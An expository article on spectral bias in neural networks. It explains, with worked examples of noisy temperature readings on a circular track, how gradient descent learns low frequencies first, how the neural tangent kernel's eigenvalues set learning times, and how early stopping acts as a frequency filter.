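# Spectral bias and what neural networks can learn from noisy data

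## Signal, noise and the frequency of a function

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the smooth, slowly varying part of a function before its fast oscillations. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) described the same behaviour in *Frequency Principle* under its other name, the frequency principle.

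Real training data nearly always contain errors. If random errors appear mostly as rapid variation, a network that learns slow variation first will reach a good fit before it copies the errors, and stopping training at that point limits the effect of noise. The network's slowness to learn rapid variation would also make it miss real fine detail. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes both effects to spectral bias, which it says usefully restrains the fit in some tasks but gets in the way in scientific and engineering problems whose solutions contain high frequencies.

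### One problem on a circle

Picture a circular running track with n thermometers spaced evenly around it. Let x, between 0 and 1, be the position along the track, so that x = 0 and x = 1 are the same spot. The true temperature at x is f(x), the signal. Thermometer j stands at x_j = j/n and reads

y_j = f(x_j) + ε_j

where ε_j is noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ², independent from one thermometer to the next. The task is to predict the temperature anywhere on the track from the n readings.

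A neural network enters as a function f_θ(x) with a large number of adjustable parameters θ. Training tries to lower the mean squared error on the examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_j (f_θ(x_j) − y_j)²

and gradient descent does this in small steps: compute how L responds to a slight change in each parameter, move all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces L, repeat many thousands of times. The formula contains the readings y_j and nowhere the true temperatures. A step that copies a thermometer's error into the curve lowers L just as a step towards the truth does.

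What anyone wants from the curve is a low test error, meaning a low average squared error on fresh readings. A fresh reading carries its own noise, which nothing in the training data can predict, so

test error = σ² + average over x of (f_θ(x) − f(x))².

The second term is the excess error, the only part that a better method can reduce. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, also subtract σ² when they study how much fitting noisy labels increases the error. Overfitting occurs when the training error L keeps falling while the excess error rises. Interpolation is the extreme case, where the curve passes through every reading, noise included, and L is zero. Early stopping means ending training before L reaches its minimum, usually by tracking the error on held-out examples and keeping the parameters that gave the lowest error.

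Rahaman and colleagues deliberately induced overfitting by adding a wave-shaped disturbance to the training labels for images of handwritten digits from two classes. They then measured the network's error on held-out images with clean labels. With a fast wave, the held-out error fell early in training and then rose as the network began to fit the disturbance, and making the wave taller hardly changed the lowest error. With a slow wave, a taller wave raised the lowest error. Learning slow variation first therefore protects against noise that oscillates fast. How much it helps with ordinary random noise depends on how much of that noise oscillates fast.

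### Functions as sums of waves

Any reasonably well-behaved function on the circle equals a constant plus a sum of sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles on the way round. The waves with k cycles have frequency k:

√2 cos(2πkx) and √2 sin(2πkx).

Each of these is a mode, and so is the constant. The factor √2 gives every mode an average square of 1. The weight of a mode in f is its coefficient c, the average of f(x) times the mode over the circle. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) uses the test function sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x) over one period, which has frequencies 1, 3 and 5 in equal amounts. A low-frequency function has its weight on small k. Rahaman and colleagues say such functions "vary globally without local fluctuations".

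The modes are orthogonal, meaning that the product of two different modes averages to zero. The average of f² therefore equals the sum of the squared coefficients, and the excess error equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients, so each mode's contribution can be calculated separately.

For example, suppose the track has 25 thermometers, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so that σ² = 0.25. Suppose also that the true temperature, measured from its average, is the sum of three sine waves, with coefficients of 1 at frequency 1, 0.5 at frequency 3, and 0.2 at frequency 10. Predicting zero everywhere then gives an excess error of 1 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 1.29.

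A network with spectral bias would learn these waves roughly in that order. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the target is sin(x) + sin(2x), and the network's output resembles sin(x) early in training and picks up sin(2x) later. The usual explanation, which *Spectral methods* (2026) reviews, is that in certain idealised networks the error in each mode decays exponentially, and more slowly for modes of higher frequency.

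### Function frequency and image frequency

In work on images, the word "frequency" has two meanings. Image frequency measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a single picture. A uniform grey square has only frequency zero, while a sharp edge contributes high frequencies. Function frequency measures how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that maps the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit to 0 or 1. If that function has strong high frequencies, a small change in one pixel can greatly change the output.

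Spectral bias concerns the frequency of the function a network computes, which is different from the frequencies in an image. A network that adds up pixels with plus and minus signs in a fine checkerboard pattern responds only to very high image frequencies, yet its output is a linear function of its input, which varies about as slowly as a function can. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) also separates the two and notes that "low frequencies first" need not hold for image frequency, where the order depends on the dataset. Low image frequencies often dominate real photographs, so networks may well learn them first anyway.

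Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, compared the two notions of frequency on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a disturbance to the labels that oscillates along a chosen direction in the space of images, and found that networks fitted it more easily when the direction corresponded to a low image frequency. They could not determine why. Photographs vary more along those directions, which might explain the result, but the networks' convolutional design might also be responsible.

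If a network's input lies on a circle, the frequencies of the function it computes are easy to measure by evaluating it at many evenly spaced points and computing the Fourier coefficients. This is infeasible for images with thousands of pixels, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used proxies, such as how the output varies along straight paths between pairs of images. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that there is still no known reliable way to measure the frequency of a function of many variables from scattered points, so it leaves open whether spectral bias explains why its network overfitted one of the equations it studied. Claims about frequency in one dimension therefore deserve more trust than claims about the frequency of image classifiers.

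### Independent noise falls on every frequency alike

Back on the track, the natural way to estimate a coefficient from the readings is to average over the n thermometers instead of the whole circle. Writing φ_k for any one mode,

ĉ_k = (1/n) Σ_j y_j φ_k(x_j).

The modes remain orthogonal on evenly spaced points, as the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves, provided one uses no more modes than the points can support. If f contains only those modes, the signal comes through intact and

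ĉ_k = c_k + (1/n) Σ_j ε_j φ_k(x_j).

The last term is the noise's contribution. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the term has variance (σ²/n²) Σ_j φ_k(x_j)². The sum of φ_k² over the n points equals n for every mode, so the variance is σ²/n at every frequency. Random errors at 25 thermometers are as likely to correlate with a slow wave as with a fast one. Muthukumar and colleagues get the same σ²/n by fitting waves to pure noise, and Rahaman and colleagues note that independent noise has, on average, a flat spectrum.

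In the example, σ²/n is 0.01, so each estimated coefficient has a typical error of 0.1. The estimate is 1 ± 0.1 for the wave at frequency 1 and 0.2 ± 0.1 for the wave at frequency 10. The constant and the other 22 sines and cosines have true coefficients of zero, so their estimates are 0 ± 0.1. Across all 25 coefficients, the noise variances add up to 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, which equals σ².

The constant and the waves up to frequency 3 make up 7 of the 25 modes, so they carry 28% of the noise. Noise is high-frequency only in the sense that most modes are. Adding thermometers spreads the noise over more modes. With 2,500 thermometers, each coefficient would have a noise variance of 0.0001, and the same seven low-frequency modes would carry 0.28% of the noise.

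### What 25 points cannot show

The example has 25 coefficients because 25 points support only 25 distinguishable modes: the constant, plus a sine and a cosine for each frequency from 1 to 12. At x_j = j/25, a sine wave at frequency 26 has the value sin(2πj/25 + 2πj). The added whole turns don't change the value, so the wave matches the one at frequency 1 at every thermometer. A sine wave at frequency 24 gives the same values with the sign reversed. Waves that agree at all the sample points are called aliases. In general, with n points, frequency k has aliases at n − k, n + k, 2n − k, 2n + k and so on, as *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) explains, so the limit on distinguishable frequencies is n/2. Muthukumar and colleagues compare aliasing to a film of a fan under a strobe light, in which a fast fan seems to stand still.

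The limit can be used to check whether an experiment has enough samples to determine its target function. In one test, Rahaman and colleagues used 200 evenly spaced inputs and waves at frequencies from 5 to 50, well below the limit of 100. A shortage of examples therefore cannot explain any delay in learning the higher frequencies.

A wave above the limit is missing from the fit and also distorts it at a lower frequency. If the true temperature also includes a sine at frequency 20 with coefficient 0.3, that sine has the same values at 25 points as a sine at frequency 5 with coefficient −0.3. A fit that uses only frequencies up to 12 will therefore include the false sine at frequency 5. The excess error grows by 0.09 for the missing wave and by another 0.09 for the false one. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*,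 extend this idea to regression in general. They treat noise and unmodelled signal alike, as parts of the data that the model leaves out and that corrupt the parts it includes.

Even spacing is a special case that *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* calls an "ultra-toy" model. At scattered points, the aliases are no longer exact and the modes are only roughly orthogonal, but n readings still cannot determine more than n coefficients.

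### Bias and variance

Suppose that a fit has taken over a share s_k of each estimated coefficient, from 0 for a mode it has not touched to 1 for a mode it has fitted completely. Its average squared error in that mode is

(1 − s_k)² c_k² + s_k² σ²/n.

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from signal not yet learned, and the second is the variance, which comes from noise already learned. Summing both terms over all modes gives the excess error. The table shows this sum for the track with 25 thermometers and its original three waves, using fits that include only the modes up to some frequency. A real network blends modes in gradually, so these fits only roughly approximate successive stages of training.

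| Highest frequency fitted | Modes | Training error | Bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant only) | 1 | 1.53 | 1.29 | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training error falls with every row of the table, while excess error is lowest at frequency 3. Noise contributes 0.07 to the excess error in that row, since the slow modes are contaminated too, and the fit lacks the real wave at frequency 10. Fitting a mode completely lowers excess error whenever c_k² exceeds σ²/n, whatever its frequency, and for this wave the values are 0.04 and 0.01. But to reach the wave, a method that fits low frequencies first must also fit 13 modes that contain only noise. Someone who knew which modes contained signal could fit just the seven slow modes and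 that one sine, for an excess error of 0.08.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* gives a general form of this trade-off for smooth functions. If f has β derivatives of bounded size, the bias left after fitting M modes shrinks at least as fast as M^(−2β), while the variance grows like σ²M/n. Setting the two equal gives a best M that grows like n^(1/(2β+1)). With β = 2, doubling the best M takes 32 times as many examples.

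In other settings, bias may not fall and variance may not rise so regularly. Transtrum and colleagues point out that engineers routinely compute the Fourier coefficients of n noisy readings, even though this is a regression with n parameters, the case in which the textbook account predicts extreme sensitivity to noise. On the track, the waves are orthogonal, so interpolation adds only σ² to the error. An interpolating curve that also uses waves above the limit can do better or worse, depending on how it divides each sampled pattern among the aliases.

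### Short of time, short of examples, or faced with noise

Whether slow learning of high frequencies limits a network turns out to be a different question in each of these cases.

Without noise, the readings from the 25 thermometers determine the wave at frequency 10 exactly, because it lies below the limit. A network that misses it has not trained for long enough. Slow learning is then only a disadvantage, and it can be a large one. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes many situations in which the high-frequency error remains noticeable after the loss has effectively levelled off, so a flat training curve is poor evidence that the network has learned the fast waves.

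No amount of training on those 25 readings will reveal a wave at frequency 20, because detecting it takes at least 41 thermometers. With only 25, many curves pass through the same readings, and a network with spectral bias will tend towards the slow one, with its wave at frequency 5. That is a sensible guess for most temperatures on a running track, but it is wrong here. When examples are scarce, spectral bias amounts to an assumption that f varies slowly, and its usefulness depends on whether that assumption suits the problem.

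The wave at frequency 10 is visible in the noisy readings and worth learning, but a network that learns in order of frequency reaches it only after fitting the noise in between. Stopping at frequency 3 loses 0.04 of signal but avoids 0.14 of variance, so it lowers the total error. If that wave's coefficient were 0.5 instead of 0.2, stopping there would lose 0.25 to avoid the same 0.14, and the total error would rise.

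## What spectral bias is and why it arises

A neural network has spectral bias if it learns low frequencies faster than high ones. For example, if the training data contain a slow wave and a fast wave, gradient descent on such a network needs more steps to remove 95% of the error in the fast wave than in the slow one. Rahaman and colleagues described this as a "frequency-dependent learning speed".

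Even if a network learns low frequencies faster, its final function may not be smooth. In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) trained a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, on samples of the slow wave sin(πx) taken one unit apart. The network settled on the slow wave when it started from ordinary random weights. When it started from weights that already produced the faster wave sin(10πx), it fitted every sample but kept the fast wave. The two waves have the same values at the sample points, an effect called aliasing, so removing the fast wave would not reduce the training error.

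Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained nine image classifiers first on shuffled labels, as a stand-in for a high-frequency start, and then on the correct ones. Every classifier still fitted its training images perfectly, but on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 87% to 63% for ResNet-50 and from 87% to 81% for DenseNet. Training on shuffled labels changes more about a network than its frequencies, so this is weaker evidence than the one-dimensional test.

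Spectral bias differs from a general preference for simple solutions because frequency measures only one kind of complexity. The formula sin(80πx) is as short as sin(2πx), yet a network with spectral bias may need more than a thousand times as long to learn it. The same network quickly learns a sum of several slow waves with arbitrary coefficients, even though that sum takes many more numbers to write down.

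### The experiments of 2018

Two groups reported the effect almost simultaneously in 2018, and *Spectral methods* credits both. In their 200-sample test, Rahaman and colleagues built the target from ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, ..., 50, each with a random phase. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units, using the whole training set at every step. During training, they divided the network's Fourier coefficient at each of the ten frequencies by the target's amplitude there, and found that the network matched the low frequencies first.

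They then repeated the test with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. The highest-frequency wave now contributed 100 times as much to the loss as the lowest, so a method that reduced the largest error first would have started with it. The network still learned the lower frequencies first. They also nudged the weights of a trained network in random directions and found that its high-frequency coefficients deteriorated much sooner than its low-frequency ones. They concluded that only finely tuned combinations of weights can express high-frequency waves.

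In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) trained a network on the target sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to multiples of 2. The network learned the three main frequencies in ascending order, even though the higher frequencies again had larger amplitudes. They saw the same order on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where they measured frequency along the single direction in which the images vary most. The order held for networks with one layer and with tens of layers, for ReLU and the smooth activation function tanh, and for several variants of gradient descent.

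When Xu and colleagues drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the network's initial output fluctuated wildly and they could no longer see a clear order in which it learned frequencies. Networks with either setting fitted the training data, but the one with large starting weights predicted poorly between the training points.

Rahaman and colleagues explained why networks learn low frequencies before high ones by analyzing the functions that ReLU networks compute. These functions are made of flat pieces joined at creases, and their Fourier coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/k², where k is the frequency. The weights also limit how large the coefficients can be. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, so the network fits high frequencies later, and the weights did grow as it fitted higher frequencies. This gives a reason for the order but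 doesn't predict how long each frequency takes to learn.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

A timetable comes from following the network's predictions during training instead of its parameters. Let r_j = f_θ(x_j) − y_j be the current error at thermometer j. A small step of gradient descent moves every parameter θ_p in proportion to its effect on the loss, and each of those moves changes the prediction at every position x. Adding up the changes with the chain rule gives

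df_θ(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j K(x, x_j) r_j

K(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f_θ(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f_θ(x′)/∂θ_p)

where t is training time, scaled to absorb a constant factor. K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It is large when the parameters that matter for the prediction at x′ also matter at x, so that correcting an error at x′ moves the prediction at x as well.

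The formula holds for any network that trains in tiny steps, but K generally changes as the parameters change. In a very wide network, with the usual scaling of the weights, each parameter moves by a negligible amount, even though all of them together change the output substantially. K then keeps its starting value, and the errors at the training points obey a linear equation with fixed coefficients:

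dr_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j.

Such an equation splits into independent parts. Suppose φ_k is a pattern of errors that the kernel only rescales, meaning that (1/n) Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) φ_k(x_j) = λ_k φ_k(x_i). This makes φ_k an eigenfunction, or mode, of the kernel, with eigenvalue λ_k. If e_k is the amount of that mode in the error, then de_k/dt = −λ_k e_k, and so

e_k(t) = e_k(0) exp(−λ_k t).

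The error in mode k falls to 37% of its initial value after time 1/λ_k and to 5% after 3/λ_k. By time t, a network that starts from zero output has fit a fraction s_k = 1 − exp(−λ_k t) of the estimated coefficient ĉ_k, including its noise.

### Why fast waves have small eigenvalues

On the circular track, with evenly spaced thermometers and inputs given as points on a circle, the kernel depends only on the distance u between two positions. Try the error pattern sin(2πkx). The kernel's effect on it at x is an average over u of K(u) sin(2πk(x − u)), and the sine splits into

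sin(2πkx) cos(2πku) − cos(2πkx) sin(2πku).

Because K(u) is the same in both directions, the second term averages to zero. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λ_k = average over u of K(u) cos(2πku).

So the sine waves are the modes, and the eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel.

The kernel of an ordinary ReLU network peaks at u = 0, so fitting one reading moves nearby predictions in the same direction. The corrections needed at neighbouring thermometers have the same sign for a slow wave, so they reinforce each other, but opposite signs for a fast wave, so they mostly cancel.

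How quickly λ_k falls depends on how sharp the peak is. In 2019 Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked this out for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer in which only the weights into that layer train. With θ as the angle between two points on the circle, their kernel is

K(θ) = (1/4π)(1 + cos θ)(π − |θ|),

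which comes to a point at θ = 0. The Fourier coefficients of a function with a pointed peak fall as 1/k². Up to a common factor, the exact eigenvalues are 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards, (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k, and 1/π² + 1/8 for k = 1. The table gives the resulting learning times relative to frequency 1.

| Frequency | Time under a pure 1/k² law | Time from the exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
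| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 217 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3,570 |

The rule of thumb that frequency 40 takes about 1,600 times as long to learn as frequency 1 underestimates the ratio for this network, because the eigenvalue for frequency 1 includes an additional 1/8. Between frequencies 5 and 40, the ratio is 64 in both columns.

Basri and colleagues tested the law by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. The number of steps grew with frequency k as k^1.93 for a network with one hidden layer, k^1.94 for one with five, and k^2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and shortcut connections between them. The deeper networks had only 256 units per layer, so the law roughly held outside the infinitely wide networks for which theory derives it. A demonstration with two waves at once fits the law less well. The network matched the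 wave at frequency 4 after 50 passes through the data, but took about 22,000 to match the sum of the waves at frequencies 4 and 14. That is about 440 times as many passes, whereas the law predicts about 12 times as many. The two fits may not have been equally accurate.

The time needed to learn a pattern grows faster with its frequency when the inputs have more dimensions. For data spread evenly over an ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues predicted that the time to learn frequency k would grow as k³, and they measured exponents between 2.7 and 3.1. For a sphere in d-dimensional space, the predicted growth is roughly k^d, so with d = 10, doubling the frequency multiplies the time by about 1,000.

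### Uneven sampling

Now crowd the thermometers together on one part of the track. The pointed peak still decides what happens at high frequencies. The second derivative of K is mostly a negative spike at distance zero, so differentiating the eigenvalue equation twice gives approximately

λ φ″(x) = −c p(x) φ(x)

where p(x) is the density of thermometers at x and c is a constant. If p is constant, the solutions are sine waves with λ proportional to 1/k², as before. If p varies, each mode oscillates quickly where thermometers are dense and slowly where they are sparse, with a local frequency proportional to √p. The follow-up by Basri's group, *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), gives the corresponding learning time on the circle: a wave of frequency κ takes a time proportional to κ²/p.

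A network therefore learns faster where the data is denser. If one half of the track has four times the density of the other, the network learns the same wave in the denser half in a quarter of the time. At any given moment, the fit in that half contains waves of about twice the frequency, so stopping training cuts off the two halves at different frequencies.

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) points out that the theory at the time covered evenly spread data and densities that change in steps, whereas most real training sets are highly clustered. Experimenters still observed the bias on clustered data, but no theory explained it.

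### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

*Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a study of networks with learnable activation functions, measures spectral bias by the gap between the eigenvalues of low-frequency and high-frequency modes. If all the eigenvalues were equal, the network would learn every frequency at the same speed.

The choice of which weights to train also affects the gap in learning speed between low and high frequencies. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (Macià and Nakamura, 2026) proves convergence and spectral bias for a ReLU model in which the creases stay at preset positions and only the output weights (plus a straight line) are trained. The result doesn't require random initialization or infinite width. After n steps of size ε, the error in mode j is multiplied by (1 − 2ελ_j)^n,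 where λ_j is the mode's eigenvalue. Producing a function from the trained weights is equivalent to integrating them twice, which divides a wave of frequency k by about k². The eigenvalue contains the square of that factor, so it falls roughly as 1/k⁴, and frequency 40 would take about 2.6 million times as long to learn as frequency 1.

Architecture can also make it impossible for a network to represent some frequencies. Basri and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden ReLU layer cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or higher on the circle if its units lack bias terms, the constants that shift each unit's threshold. They trained the output weights of such a network on 51 samples of cos(3θ). The network matched all 51 with a combination of even frequencies, but its output between the samples was badly wrong.

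*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* states that the strength of the bias depends crucially on the activation function, and that ReLU and its relatives weaken the bias because their kinks can build functions that are not smooth. This agrees with the kernel analysis, in which a kink in the activation produces the pointed peak and the 1/k² law, while an infinitely smooth kernel has eigenvalues that eventually fall faster than any power of k. Scale also matters, because units that oscillate rapidly over the range of the data narrow the kernel and speed up the learning of high frequencies. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained networks with ReLU, Gaussian and sine activations on a sum of six waves at frequencies 5 to 30. All of the networks learned the waves in order of frequency, but at different rates, and changing the starting weights also changed the rates.

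Another option, and often the first one engineers try when they want to reduce the bias, is to re-encode the input, for instance as a long list of sines of x with random frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) gives a formula for the eigenvalues when such a list feeds a very deep and wide network. If the random frequencies have mean zero and standard deviation s, the eigenvalue at frequency ω (in radians per unit of x) is proportional to exp(−ω²/2s²). With s = 8, frequency 16 takes 7.4 times as long to learn as the constant. With s = 16, it takes only 1.6 times as long.

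The geometry of the inputs matters for a similar reason. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies more easily when the data lie on a more convoluted curve or surface in the input space. A winding curve puts points that are close along the curve farther apart in the input space.

### How general is the principle?

The 1/k² law holds only for particular networks and data, but a much weaker result holds in almost every case. Ramasinghe and colleagues considered data within a bounded region and any model whose output is differentiable in its parameters almost everywhere, which includes all the networks in current use. By the formula for df_θ(x)/dt, the output's rate of change at any moment of training is a weighted sum of n functions of x, one for each training example. The Riemann–Lebesgue lemma implies that the Fourier transform of each of these functions on a bounded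 region tends to zero at high frequency. The same is therefore true of their weighted sum, so at any moment of training, the rate at which a frequency component of the output changes tends to zero as the frequency increases.

The proof does not require infinite width, but it does not give a rate or the order in which a network learns frequencies. A model that learned frequency 1,000 before frequency 1 would be consistent with the result, as long as its learning speed eventually fell at frequencies far above 1,000.

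Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, obtain a stronger result for models that add up a fixed set of functions, such as polynomials, with trainable coefficients. Under conditions on those functions, the target and the step size, the ratio of the model's amplitude to the target's tends to zero at high frequency, uniformly over all of training. They also separate two reasons for a weak response, low capacity and low speed. Capacity is the fraction of a wave that the model can represent, and speed is the average rate at which it learns that fraction. The early response is the product of the two, so a wave with capacity 1 and speed 0.1 starts out as slowly as a wave with capacity 0.1 and speed 1. With enough training, the model will recover all of the first wave, but it quickly captures a tenth of the second wave's amplitude and never captures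 more.

Wang and Gu also prove that one of two frequencies takes longer to learn when certain bounds on their learning times do not overlap. In common cases the higher frequency takes longer, but they state that lower frequencies do not always converge faster.

### A bias towards the main modes of the data

The kernel's modes were sine waves in the derivation because the thermometers were evenly spaced on a circle. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) studies a case where the kernel has different modes. Its networks take in a whole function, the forcing in the Poisson equation from physics, and return another, the equation's solution. If the network is a single trainable matrix, the error in each mode decays at a rate equal to the variance of the training inputs in that mode. When the inputs contain all frequencies equally, the network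 learns every frequency at the same speed, so there is no spectral bias. When the variance falls with frequency k as 1/k⁴, the network learns low frequencies first because the data contain more of them.

For nonlinear networks with ordinary fully connected layers, the slow modes of the kernel were spread over many sine waves, and the error left after training was about the same size at every frequency. The true solution shrinks as frequency rises, so the error relative to the solution grew, as k² for the even inputs and as k⁴ for the smooth ones. Such growth is the usual sign of spectral bias, but here no sine wave had been learned more slowly than another, so a plot of relative error alone can mislead. The 2018 tests with rising amplitudes avoid this problem, because an equal error at every frequency would have made the relative error largest for the low-frequency waves, and both groups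 saw the reverse.

Combette and colleagues reach a similar view by letting the width and then the depth of a network go to infinity, with starting weights tuned so that differences between inputs survive through the layers. The neural tangent kernel then becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for different inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the correlation between the inputs themselves. The network therefore learns the main patterns of variation in the dataset first, and it learns low frequencies first only if they dominate those patterns.

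In their example, the input is again a list of sines with random frequencies, but the frequencies are centred on μ instead of zero. With μ = 40 and s = 8, their formula predicts that the network learns frequency 40 about 134,000 times as fast as a constant. Their theory covers bounded, smooth activations such as tanh and sine, but not ReLU. Experiments on finite sine and tanh networks agreed with the predicted kernel.

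### When the kernel changes during training

The exponential law requires a kernel that stays constant during training. In a network of finite width, the formula for df_θ(x)/dt still holds at every instant, but the kernel in it changes. A mode that is learned slowly at first may later speed up or mix with others, in which case the initial 1/λ_k no longer gives its learning time. Combette and colleagues note that the ratio of depth to width controls how far a network departs from the wide-network limit, so deep, narrow networks depart the most.

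In 2019, Basri and colleagues found that finite networks followed the predicted law, but they tested simple networks on artificial data and left open whether the fixed-kernel theory describes large real systems. Ainslie and colleagues avoid assuming a fixed kernel by computing the kernel over the last steps of training, including the effect of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's step. That kernel accounts for the error left at the end of training, but it can't be used to predict from the start how long the network will take to learn each frequency. If the kernel adapts to the target during training, the network may learn a high-frequency pattern much sooner than its starting eigenvalues imply.

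## Early stopping as a frequency filter

Because the error in each mode decays exponentially at its own speed, a very wide network that starts from zero output and stops training at time t keeps the share

s_k(t) = 1 − exp(−λ_k t)

of each estimated coefficient ĉ_k. Stopping at time t therefore gives the same function as a short calculation with no network in it: estimate every coefficient from the readings, multiply each by its s_k(t), and add up the modes.

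Engineers call this a low-pass filter because it passes slow waves and mostly blocks fast ones. The cutoff is gradual. If λ_k = 1/k², the network has learned 63% of the wave at frequency √t, and the share is close to 100% well below that frequency and close to zero well above it. At t = 65 the network has learned 93% of the wave at frequency 5, 48% at frequency 10, 15% at frequency 20 and 4% at frequency 40. At t = 1,600 it has learned 98% at frequency 20, 63% at frequency 40 and 15% at frequency 100.

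The formula assumes very small training steps. With steps of size ε, (1 − ελ_k)^T replaces exp(−λ_k t) after T steps, which makes little difference as long as ελ_k is small. If the network's output isn't zero before training, a fraction exp(−λ_k t) of its initial component in mode k also remains, so early stopping preserves any fast waves in the initial output. Theorists usually avoid this by initializing the units in pairs whose outputs cancel.

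Mathematicians used the same filter on inverse problems, which involve recovering a cause from blurred or indirect measurements, before anyone applied it to neural networks. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces it to work on these problems from 1974 and to a 1989 study that found early stopping effective for neural networks.

### The error as a sum over modes

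Let θ_k be the target's true coefficient in mode k (the c_k of the earlier formulas, not a parameter of the network). Putting s_k(t) into the formula for bias and variance gives the excess error of a network stopped at time t:

E(t) = Σ_k exp(−2λ_k t) θ_k² + Σ_k (1 − exp(−λ_k t))² σ²/n.

The first sum, the signal missed, shrinks as training goes on. The second, the noise fitted, grows until every mode contributes its full σ²/n.

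Suppose 1,000 thermometers sit on the circular track, each with noise variance 1, so that σ²/n = 0.001. Let λ_k = 1/k², so that the learning time of frequency 1 is the unit of time. The true temperature is the sum of three waves, with squared coefficients of 1 at frequency 1, 0.25 at frequency 5 and 0.01 at frequency 40. Gradient descent fits both a sine and a cosine at every frequency up to 500, about 1,000 modes in all. Predicting zero everywhere would give an excess error of 1.26.

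| Stopping time t | Cutoff √t | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.376 | 0.001 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.122 | 0.006 | 0.128 |
| 65 | 8 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| no stopping | 500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The error is lowest, about 0.026, near t = 65. By then the network has learned frequency 1 completely and frequency 5 almost completely, but has hardly started on frequency 40. The error then rises slowly, because the number of modes below the cutoff grows only as √t. Fitting the highest-frequency modes to 98% would take until t = 1,000,000. The last row treats the interpolating curve as a sum of waves below the frequency limit of 500. A real kernel also puts some weight on waves above that limit, which changes the final error.

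### What it costs to reach frequency 40

The wave at frequency 40 has the same problem as the one at frequency 10 on the track with 25 thermometers. Fitting its sine and cosine would add 0.002 of noise error and recover 0.01 of signal, and someone who knew the three frequencies could fit just those six modes for an excess error of 0.006. Gradient descent has to fit the noise at the lower frequencies first, and because its cutoff is gradual, it also fits part of the noise above 40. By the time it has learned 63% of the wave, noise has added 0.082 to the error, about eight times the 0.01 that fitting the whole wave would recover.

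If the wave at frequency 40 is as strong as the one at frequency 5, with a squared coefficient of 0.25, the best stopping time is much later, at about t = 2,100. By then the network has learned 73% of the frequency-40 wave. The lowest excess error is about 0.112, while the estimator that knows the frequencies still has an excess error of 0.006.

The extra error comes from how late the network learns frequency 40 relative to the other frequencies, not from how slowly it learns overall. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 would cut the training time by a factor of 100 and leave every error in the table unchanged. Swapping the eigenvalues of frequencies 2 and 40 would reduce the lowest error from 0.112 to 0.017. The network would still fit the same total noise at every moment, because the set of eigenvalues would be the same, but it would finish learning the strong wave at frequency 40 long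 before t = 65.

The gradual cutoff also adds to the excess error. With the strong wave, a sharp filter that kept all the modes up to frequency 40 and no others would have an excess error of 0.080, so about 0.03 of the 0.112 comes from the gradual cutoff and most of the rest from the order in which the modes are learned.

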